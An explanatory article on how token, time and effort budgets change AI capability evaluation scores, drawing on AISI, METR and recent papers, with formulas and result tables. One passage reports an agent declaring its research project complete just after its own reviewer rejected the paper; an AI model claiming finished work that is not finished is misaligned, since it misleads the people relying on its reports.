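# How compute budgets change what AI capability evaluations measure

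## What a compute budget is and why a test score depends on it

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers, independent researchers and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) give a model a set of tasks, for example repairing a program or breaking into a simulated computer network, and report how often it succeeds. The model needs computation to attempt a task, and somebody has to decide how much it may use. That allowance is the compute budget. Many recent models do better when they can work for longer, so the same model can score low under a small budget and much higher under a large one.

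### One task, from prompt to stop

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a coding task in which the model has to fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. Typically, a program starts the attempt by sending the model a prompt that describes the bug and lists tools for reading files, editing files and running the tests. The model writes out some reasoning and then a request to read the files that handle logins. It cannot open files itself, so the program opens them, adds their contents below the request and sends the whole conversation back. The model reasons some more, asks for an edit, runs the tests, sees an error and tries something else. When it submits its fix, a grader (here, mainly two automated tests that try an empty password and a missing one) returns a pass or a fail. If the model reaches a limit before submitting,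 the program stops it.

One such attempt, from the first prompt to the point where it stops, is called a run. The program around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. A model that uses tools over many steps in this way is usually called an agent. Anthropic points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

A compute budget is most often set as a number of tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. A token budget caps the total number of tokens the model may read and write in one run, including its reasoning. Evaluators also cap steps, hours or money.

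The number of tokens processed grows much faster than the conversation, because the scaffold resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens, half from the model and half from the tools. After 50 steps the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 2.5 million tokens, nearly all of them repeats. Providers store the results of earlier processing (called caching) and charge less for the repeated tokens, and evaluators differ on how to count them. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counted cached input in full, against a target of 100 million tokens per task. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) allowed 5 million tokens and ten hours per run, but counted each cached input token as a tenth of a fresh one and each output token as two fresh ones. Under that scheme, the 50-step run above would count as about 0.4 million tokens. A token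 budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator explains how the tokens were counted.

Chance affects what a model writes, so two runs at the same task can end differently. Evaluators therefore repeat the runs and report a success rate, the share that pass. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines the measured quantity as A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B), the expected success rate of a model M under a protocol π, given the tasks D, the information I that the model can see, the environment E, the harness H and the budget B. If an evaluator raises only B, A can go up even though the model is the same. AISI's *More compute, more capability* criticizes single-number scores because they don't show how much compute the agent could use before it had to stop.

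### Compute before the test and compute during it

Training compute is the computation used to set a model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation the trained model uses while working on a task. The weights don't change during a run, and the model loses access to the conversation when the run ends. If the model found the login fix yesterday after 40 steps, it has to start over today unless somebody has trained it on the record of yesterday's run or pasted that record into the prompt.

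The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps), according to the drafting chairs' statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act. This threshold applies to training compute and does not determine how much computation a user will later spend on a single task.

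Most of the training happens long before an evaluator sees the model. Still, the evaluator has some control over both quantities. The cap on a run limits inference compute. The evaluator can also add training compute by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further, on examples of the relevant kind of work, before the test starts. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, published an example protocol in March 2024 that tells evaluators to iterate on fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds using practice tasks and only then to run the real ones. An evaluator who skips the fine-tuning has set the extra training budget to zero, whether or not the write-up mentions it. (Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, which complicates the reading of the result.)

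### Elicitation, and why a score is a lower bound

This preparatory work is called elicitation. It uses prompting, tools, compute or training to bring out what a model can do. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and picking the best, and having several copies of a model criticise each other. AISI cites research in which gains from such techniques were comparable to multiplying training compute by five to twenty. Many of these techniques use extra inference compute. Generating ten candidate answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, so a tight token budget also limits which techniques an evaluator can try.

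A success shows that the model can do the task at least some of the time, provided that the grader works and the answer was not in the training data. A failure is weaker evidence that the model can't do the task, because a different prompt, tool or compute cap might have worked. The success rate under any one protocol is therefore a lower bound on the rate under the best protocol, apart from sampling error. Extra compute sometimes makes answers worse, but the bound still holds because the best protocol can stop early.

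It is harder to tell how far the measured rate lies below the best one, because nobody can try every protocol. METR proposed asking whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance. If a developer's own team tried for a month and could not get much more out of the model, METR took that as moderately good evidence that others would also need a large effort, though it added that the team might have missed an easy trick. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) instead used deliberately simple methods, with large budgets and one shared scaffold. It describes its results as a conservative lower bound, even though its main experiment allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per run.

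### Failures at the cap

Suppose a task takes a model 8 million tokens, but the evaluator caps each run at 2 million. The scaffold stops the model a quarter of the way through, and the run counts as a failure. The evaluator repeats the run nine times and gets the same result, so the success rate is 0 out of 10. The ten runs used 20 million tokens in total, enough for two full attempts, but no number of repeats at this cap would produce a success.

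These failures are budget-censored, meaning that the run reached its cap and might or might not have succeeded with more compute. The term comes from statistics. If a medical study ends while some patients are still alive, the researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long. Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, treat agent runs the same way. Let T be the amount of work the agent needs to succeed, with T = ∞ if it never would, and let C be the point at which the evaluator stops it. (They count T in interactions, but the same logic applies to tokens.) The evaluator observes the smaller of T and C, and whether the run had succeeded by then. A run that stops at C without success shows only that T > C. In the example, that means T > 2 million. T could be 8 million or infinite, and a table of results would show a zero in either case.

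Many runs fail for reasons other than running out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recorded why each of their runs stopped. In the condition where the scaffold told the model whether each submitted answer was correct, 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, had used up their 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering problems, about 1% of the failed runs had used up their 30 million. Nearly all the other SWE-Bench Pro failures ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer and a second model, which watched for repetition, stopped the run. A higher token cap would not have changed these outcomes. But the evaluators also chose the repetition rule, and a looser one might have let a few of those runs recover.

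Agents also stop early. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), both runs ended with less than half of the money for model calls spent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. *When Agents Slow Down* handled early exits by reopening the session until the agent had used its target budget. Sometimes the test is at fault. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench in which the graders could look for a script at a location the instructions had never specified. To interpret a score of zero, an evaluator needs to know how each run ended, which the success rate alone doesn't show.

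### What hangs on the result

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government changes what it will allow or how heavily it protects a model. Developers who sign the European Commission's code define risk tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. A developer may release the model only after judging the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding the model, restricting access or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again. METR's 2024 protocol tied scores to similar decisions, including whether a company should deploy a model, use it internally or even possess its weights, since someone might steal them.

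A false "cannot do it" result can therefore put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives a hypothetical case: a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If the threshold were 20%, the 2-million-token test would clear the model for release without the stronger safeguards, and anyone willing to pay for longer runs could then use the ability the test missed. To guard against this, the code calls for a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, lists test-time compute and fine-tuning among the things to adjust, and requires compute budgets "adequate" for long runs and re-runs. It does not specify how many tokens are adequate. AISI found that some organisations now report their inference limits, but not consistently.

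Evaluators cannot avoid the problem by removing the cap, although raising it moderately costs less than one might expect. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. At that average, running a hundred tasks five times each would cost $5,000. But a failing run can use its entire allowance, and on AISI's cyber tasks each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points as the last. Ten more doublings would multiply the cap by roughly a thousand, and the bill could rise to about $5 million for one model. In 2024, METR was aiming for under $2 million per evaluation because it thought a developer might need ten a year. Even a $5 million evaluation could not show that a model can never do a task, because at any finite cap that failure looks the same as one where the model only needed more tokens.

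Fixed caps were a sensible compromise while models stalled early. METR set its 2024 budgets at a minimum of twice the cost of paying a human to do the task, explaining that agents generally did not make good use of much more compute. AISI similarly reports that models in this period lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long stretches, so larger budgets mostly just increased the cost of testing. This began to change after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Caps changed more slowly, and AISI's February 2026 estimate of how fast cyber ability was growing, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, still used a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In March 2026, AISI and the security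 company Irregular reported that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and that they solved some tasks only near the end of these long runs.

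## Capability as a curve over inference compute

A capability curve plots performance against the compute allowed, so it shows how much a score depends on the compute cap, which a single score does not. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solved 43% of its tasks with a cap of 10 million tokens per run. If nearly all the successes came within the first million tokens, a cap of 2 million would have produced about the same score. If successes were still coming in at 9 million, the score depends heavily on the choice of cap.

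### How to build the curve

McFadyen and colleagues build their curves from long runs. For each run i they take a final score s_i, which on a pass-or-fail task is 1 if any of the model's submissions was correct and 0 otherwise. They also record κ_i, the number of tokens the run had used when it first earned that score. The run then contributes

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve is the mean of S_i(t) over all the runs. Take five runs with a cap of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.4 million, 2 million and 7 million tokens, and the other two never do. The curve stays at zero until 0.4 million, steps up to 20%, reaches 40% at 2 million and 60% at 7 million, and remains there until the cap.

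One set of long runs also gives a score for every smaller budget, assuming the model would have worked the same way under a smaller cap. An agent told that it has few tokens left might submit a rough answer sooner, in which case the curve is somewhat too low at small budgets.

The most useful number on the curve is its slope at the cap, since this indicates whether the evaluator stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues define it as

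g_cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2),

where y is the height of the curve. The top line is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing by log10(2), which is about 0.30, turns it into a gain per tenfold increase. If a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at 10 million, the slope is 3 / 0.30, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. (Nothing in the formula guarantees that the next tenfold increase would deliver those 10 points.) As a convention, the paper treats a slope below 1 point as weak remaining growth, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. A curve that has become this flat has reached a plateau, at least under the protocol tested.

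That threshold is very sensitive to single runs. One benchmark had only twelve tasks, so with five runs of each, one success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, which is a slope of 5.5. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, two late successes among 500 runs are enough to put a curve above the threshold. Whether a model falls just above or just below it therefore means little.

The same check works for time limits. *RealClawBench* (2026), a benchmark made from developers' real sessions with agents, capped its runs at 600 seconds. A cap of 300 seconds would have lost 301 successes, while raising it to 900 seconds added only 38. That is about 1,000 successes per tenfold increase in time below the cap and a little over 200 above it. Successes were still increasing beyond 600 seconds, but much more slowly.

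### What typical budgets miss

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic's Claude Opus line and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 line. Besides TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the models attempted FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many academic fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations, which a second model grades against doctors' criteria). Each model made five runs per task with oracle feedback, in which the scaffold told it whether each submission was correct, and five without, in which the scaffold only acknowledged the submission. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary that the model had written. This step, called compaction, kept long runs within the amount of text the model can take in at once.

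The paper also uses earlier AISI data from two cyber tests, collected with feedback only. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness. The other, The Last Ones, is a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, with caps from 5 million to 100 million tokens per run, although only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

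To find out how much a typical evaluation would have missed, the team needed to know the typical token budget, but 42 of the 61 published sources they checked gave no token limit. For the two software benchmarks, they had to convert time and turn limits into tokens, using the number of tokens their own runs had consumed when they reached those limits. The table gives the mean gain from the typical budget to the cap, over the six models and both feedback conditions. Where typical budgets span a range, the gain is measured from the upper end. The last column is a further calculation that divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

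| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap tested | Mean gain ± spread (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M | 10M | +11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5M | +11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9M–7.3M | 10M | +1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5M–16M | 30M | +0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10M | +0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

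The TerminalBench row shows a gain of only 1.3 points, but the cap was just 1.4 times the typical budget, and the curve rose nearly as steeply per tenfold increase as the one for FrontierMath. The starting point is also high, because it corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, whereas the median limit is 15 minutes. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times the usual one barely raised the score.

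The spreads for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are about as large as the gains, so the average gain describes few of the models well. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with the feedback and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath result is based on twelve tasks, so each problem counts for more than 8 points.

AISI's blog post on the same research reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The table starts at larger budgets, which explains the apparent contradiction between the two results. One million tokens is near the low end of typical budgets for TerminalBench, and most of the improvement happens between there and 7.3 million, where the table starts. For SWE-Bench Pro, the blog post's range ends at 10 million tokens, before the table's begins at 16 million.

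The percentages are probably also relative gains. The post reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, with a maximum of 5 million tokens. That cannot be an average in percentage points over the same runs, because the average score rose only 11.9 points from 64,000 to 5 million tokens, reaching 41.7%. A relative gain of 22% would put the score at 1 million tokens near 34%, which is consistent with that rise. So an evaluator who uses 1 million tokens for software tasks misses a lot, while one who already uses the most generous published limits misses much less.

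### Which curves were still rising

On TerminalBench, all six models were above the 1-point threshold at 10 million tokens, and on the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten tested models were above it at 50 million. Every reported score on these two benchmarks is therefore a lower bound that more tokens would probably raise. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, only Opus 4.6 was still improving without feedback, but both it and Opus 4 were still improving with feedback. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, as one would expect if a few late successes decide the classification. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens.

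The Last Ones illustrates how models can plateau for different reasons. Three of five models were still making progress at the compute cap. The two that had stopped were the oldest, Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached its limit at a low level, whereas Mythos Preview had completed most of the attack and had little left to gain.

A curve can also flatten because few runs are still going. Without feedback, 34.5% of the TerminalBench runs used their whole budget, and the curves there were still climbing. Only 7.9% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs did, because the repetition rule ended the others first. The flat end of the SWE-Bench Pro curve therefore reflects both the models and this rule. McFadyen and colleagues used a single scaffold throughout and note that a different one might have produced more growth on the benchmarks where they found little.

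According to AISI, gains differ between benchmarks because extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying out an exploit. This explanation fits the cyber tasks and HealthBench. It fits Humanity's Last Exam less well, because models gained 8 points there without tools or any feedback. It also doesn't explain why models gained so little on SWE-Bench Pro, where they can run code, though the typical budget there was already large.

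### Equal gains per doubling on cyber tasks

In their March 2026 study, AISI and Irregular each compared models released in November 2025 with earlier ones on a subset of their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both older and newer models succeeded more often with larger budgets, but the newer ones kept gaining at budgets where the older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

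AISI's roughly equal gains per doubling form a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so the slope defined above stays constant. If the slope is 10 points per tenfold increase, raising the budget from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds about 3 points. Raising it from 25 million to 50 million also adds about 3 points, but allows 25 million extra tokens per run instead of 1 million. A curve has this shape when the tokens needed for success are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, so that as many runs need between 1 and 2 million tokens as between 25 and 50 million. It must eventually flatten because success rates cannot exceed 100%.

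The evidence that the curve rises is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape. AISI notes that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and could not fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffold's. But it compared older and newer models using the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold alone is unlikely to explain why the newer ones gained more. AISI has since reported even higher scores from the latest models with budgets above 100 million tokens.

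### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model might score higher than an older one at the same cap because it solves tasks that the older model could not solve at all, because it solves the same tasks more consistently, or because it solves them with fewer tokens, so that more runs finish before the cap. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes lucky single successes. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. Efficiency is the number of output tokens that the model typically needs to solve one of those tasks.

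For each benchmark, they then regressed each quantity on release date and task difficulty. They scaled the dates so that the oldest and newest models are one unit apart. The coefficient on release date therefore estimates the difference between those two models on a task of average difficulty. The table shows the token coefficients as ratios, converted from the logarithms given in the paper.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solved task, newest ÷ oldest |
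|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | 0.68 (not significant) |
| Capture the flag | +49 | +22 | 0.25 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 0.67 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | 1.07 (not significant) |
| HealthBench | +10 | +1 (not significant) | 0.51 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 0.81 |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. On FrontierMath, the capture-the-flag tasks and TerminalBench, reach improved significantly more on the harder tasks. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, most of all on the capture-the-flag tasks, where the newest model needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest.

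Improvements in reach, reliability and efficiency all raise the score at a single budget, but they change the curve differently. Greater reach or reliability raises the curve, while solving the same tasks with a quarter of the tokens shifts it to the left, so the older model would catch up at a large enough budget.

Each model's efficiency estimate covers only the tasks it can solve. Newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, and this could hide real savings. To check for this, the team repeated the analysis on tasks that every model had solved at least twice. This left 27 of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, where the ratio was 0.40 instead of 0.25, so the newer models still saved tokens, but not as many. FrontierMath had only four such tasks, too few for an estimate. FrontierMath's large coefficients for reach and reliability are also less certain than they look, because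 newer models may have seen some of its public problems in training.

Progress is also uneven across tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### The effect of crediting the best answer

None of these curves can fall as the budget grows, because a run keeps its score once it has reached it. If a model submits the right answer after 1 million tokens and replaces it with a wrong one at 3 million, the run still counts as a success at every budget from 1 million upwards, even though a user who took the final answer would get the wrong one.

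Crediting a model with its best submission is reasonable when a user with the same checker as the evaluation could pick out that submission. For example, a test suite can confirm that a program works, and a captured flag can prove that an attack succeeded. A person who asks a medical question usually has no comparable way to tell which answer is right.

McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first submission or only the last. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Solve rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because the models kept correct answers once they had them. In a small pilot, a second model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

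HealthBench's grading is also noisy. When the team compared its automatic grader with two stronger models, on submissions where those two agreed, the grader was too generous by more than 0.2 (on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1) about 17% of the time and too harsh by that much about 18% of the time. Such errors cancel out in an average, but not when only the highest of several scores counts, because the highest score is more likely to be one of the generous ones. The HealthBench curve is therefore probably too high. If anything, this makes its lack of growth more convincing, because such noise would tend to push the curve up as submissions accumulate.

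*When Agents Slow Down* faced the same difficulty when it compared the best solutions found at different budgets on open-ended tasks. It discarded every comparison between two points in the same session, because the later point could never score lower. In the remaining comparisons, all four agent systems still improved between 100,000 and 100 million tokens. This result is only partly reassuring, because a system that made unrelated attempts and kept the best one would also improve.

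### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Longer reasoning can lower scores as well as raise them. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tests for this on purpose-built tasks. In the simplest, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then asks how many fruits there are, which is always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to about 85–90%, as it tried to use the irrelevant numbers. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Longer reasoning led some models to give less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing the models a few solved examples largely fixed this.

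The paper's most dramatic result, DeepSeek R1's drop from 70% to 30% on the counting task with five distractors, is weaker evidence that longer reasoning does harm than it appears. In that experiment, the researchers let the model reason freely, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. A confused model may write more, so long answers can be worse even if length does no harm. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, DeepSeek R1's drop did not appear. Claude Opus 4's decline is more persuasive because it appeared in both experiments.

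Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out the effect, and they did not find it on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Their results show that longer reasoning can hurt performance, but not how common this is. A 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then declines. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) estimated accuracy at intermediate points in the reasoning of six models and found that final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its earlier peak. But the peak is chosen with hindsight, so the difference can never be negative, and chance variation alone would produce some of it.

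Many developers let users choose how much effort a model spends on reasoning, typically from low to high. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models at three effort settings on 161 office-type tasks. For each setting, it reported the share of tasks that a model passed in all three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.3% at low, 34.2% at medium and 55.9% at high, while GPT-5.4 scored 57.8%, 61.5% and 60.2%. GPT-5.4's drop from medium to high is a difference of two tasks, well within what chance could produce. The more important result is that moving from low to high effort added about 24 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only about 2 for GPT-5.4.

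Several other 2026 studies found little or no benefit from more reasoning. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asked models to judge, at a fork in a long project, which direction would work out better. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 0.2 points lower at the highest effort than at the lowest, probably because the deciding evidence appeared only later in the project. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 visual problems, such as counting objects in a picture. A nearly hundredfold increase in cost raised GPT-5.5's score from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two problems to nine, which was still far below the human level. The models failed to get the right information from the image, and longer reasoning could not supply it.

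More reasoning can also lower performance. On *PointerBench* (2026), which tests whether a model can find the right spot on a screen, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with low reasoning than with none, but better with medium than with either. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026), GPT-5.4's performance at predicting prosecutors' decisions collapsed at its highest setting.

A cap on the run determines when the scaffold stops the agent, while an effort setting changes how the model works from the first step, and the two can have quite different effects. McFadyen and colleagues varied only the cap, keeping the reasoning allowance at 16,000 tokens per call to the model, the amount at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. Measuring the full effect of inference compute would require varying both, so Gema and colleagues recommend testing models at a range of reasoning lengths. An evaluator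 who used only the highest effort setting would have seen Gemini 3.1 Pro's best performance on *Claw-Eval*, but would have badly underestimated GPT-5.4 on the prosecutors' decisions.

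## Different ways to spend the same inference budget

Suppose an evaluator has a budget of 10 million tokens for one task. The model could use them all in a single run, or in ten separate runs of 1 million tokens each. Within a run, the scaffold could accept only one answer or let the model keep submitting new ones. If the model produces several candidate answers, the evaluator needs a way to choose among them, which may also use tokens. These choices can change the score substantially even when the total number of tokens is the same.

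AISI calls one long run serial allocation and several shorter runs parallel allocation. A single long run gives the agent room to explore and fix its mistakes. Separate runs can't build on each other, but a mistake in one doesn't affect the rest.

### Long runs and compaction

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The smallest window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens. If an agent's conversation grows by 2,000 tokens per step, it fills that window after 100 steps. By then the model has processed about 10 million tokens, because the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every step. Raising the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens would not let the run continue, because the window is already full.

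Compaction avoids this limit by replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary. With McFadyen and colleagues' trigger of 130,000 tokens, the agent in the example would first compact its conversation after 65 steps and about 4 million processed tokens. A run of 50 million tokens would need roughly ten compactions.

The summary may leave out something the agent needs later, such as the exact wording of an error or an approach it has already ruled out. *When Agents Slow Down* found that after the first few compactions, agents improved no faster than independent sampling, which means trying the problem from scratch several times and keeping the best attempt. This suggests that at some point starting over works as well as continuing. It doesn't show that compaction caused the slowdown, since the agents may have run out of easy improvements.

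### The chance that at least one run succeeds

The usual measure for repeated runs is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model succeeds on 2% of runs (p = 2%) and gets 50 runs (k = 50), the chance that every run fails is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success, pass@50, is therefore about 64%.

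The formula is misleading if one forgets that p depends on the length of the run. The task in the earlier example needs 8 million tokens, so p is zero for a run of 1 million, and the chance that at least one of ten such runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0)^10 = 0. A single run of 10 million tokens uses the same number of tokens in total and might well succeed.

The formula is also misleading when applied to an average success rate over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 4% of the time on one task and never on another. The average is 2%, for which the formula gives 64%. The true values of pass@50 are 87% and zero, which average to about 43%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that when success rates vary, applying the formula to their average always gives too high a figure. They also show that, for a common family of difficulty distributions, the share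 of unsolved tasks shrinks as a power of the number of runs instead of exponentially. Easy tasks are solved quickly, while hard ones continue to be solved occasionally over many more runs.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex. The evaluator runs the model n times on a task, where n is at least k, and counts the c successes. The estimate for that task is

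1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. With 10 runs, 2 successes and k = 5, it is 56/252, or 22%, so the estimate is 78%. The evaluator then averages the estimates over the tasks.

Putting the observed success rate of 20% straight into the simple formula would give only 67%. Chen and colleagues show that using a single task's observed rate this way biases the result downwards. However, the formula tends to give too high a result when used with the true average success rate over a benchmark.

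The best settings also depend on k. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. More randomness makes the typical answer worse but the hundred answers more varied, and only one of them has to be right.

### One run against ten

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two allocations by dividing the same total budget of B tokens among k = 1, 2, 5 or 10 runs of B/k tokens each. They used the early parts of their long runs as the short runs. The table gives the results at each benchmark's cap, averaged over six models, and the total budget at which ten runs begin to outperform one.

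| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Gain | Ten runs overtake one at (total tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.501 | 0.784 | +0.283 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.417 | 0.606 | +0.189 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 0.657 | 0.720 | +0.063 | 5M–10M |
| FrontierMath | 0.625 | 0.653 | +0.028 | 9M–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.673 | 0.701 | +0.028 | 23M–30M |

Splitting the inference budget across ten runs starts to help on Humanity's Last Exam once each run gets about 22,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, each run needs 2.3 to 3 million. This threshold is probably higher because a model repairing software must read the files, edit them and run the tests before it has any chance of passing, whereas a model answering an exam question without tools can make a complete attempt in a few thousand words.

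The small gains are hard to tell from nothing. On FrontierMath, 0.028 corresponds to two extra solves among 72 combinations of model and problem.

The largest gain, 28 points on HealthBench, also needs careful interpretation. McFadyen and colleagues turned HealthBench's graded scores into passes and failures by splitting them at the median, 0.38, so about half of single runs pass by construction. The 0.784 appears to mean that at least one of ten runs usually beats the median. Some of the 28 points are probably noise. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the grader's errors cancel out here because they are symmetric, but as with the HealthBench curve, even symmetric errors don't cancel when a single high score is enough.

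The result for Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable. The team checked that grader against two stronger models and found that it had wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect submissions. The checked runs contained about ten submissions each, so ten runs would contain about a hundred. At that error rate, false acceptances would account for at most about 5 points of the 19-point gain.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter runs. At the full FrontierMath budget, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models often get more out of a single long run, so they lose more when it is cut short. A second reason is that, by the pass@k formula, a model that already succeeds on nearly every run has little to gain from repeats. With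 six models, even the strongest of the five correlations between release date and gain from splitting (−0.73, on TerminalBench) falls just short of conventional statistical significance, though all five are negative.

The best allocation may lie between one long session and many short ones, though the evidence here comes from a single task, a puzzle about packing shapes. *When Agents Slow Down* divided 100 million tokens among one, three or ten sessions on this puzzle. Three sessions beat the single long one by 264 Elo points and the ten short ones by 355, which on the usual chess scale means winning about 82% and 89% of the time. The choice of three was a prediction based on when the agent's progress slowed to the pace of independent sampling.

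Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found a similar result on 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and exploit development, using a budget of 100 agents and a checker that could score every attempt. Ten teams of ten cooperating agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where that was tested. Keeping the best of many attempts works well when the attempts are good on average and differ from each other. Separate agents produce varied attempts, but these are weak on average. A single large team does stronger work but makes only one attempt.

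### Submitting more than once

A model can also submit several answers within a run, reconsidering after each one. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run. After each submission, the scaffold prompted the model to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. With oracle feedback, the scaffold also indicated whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first success.

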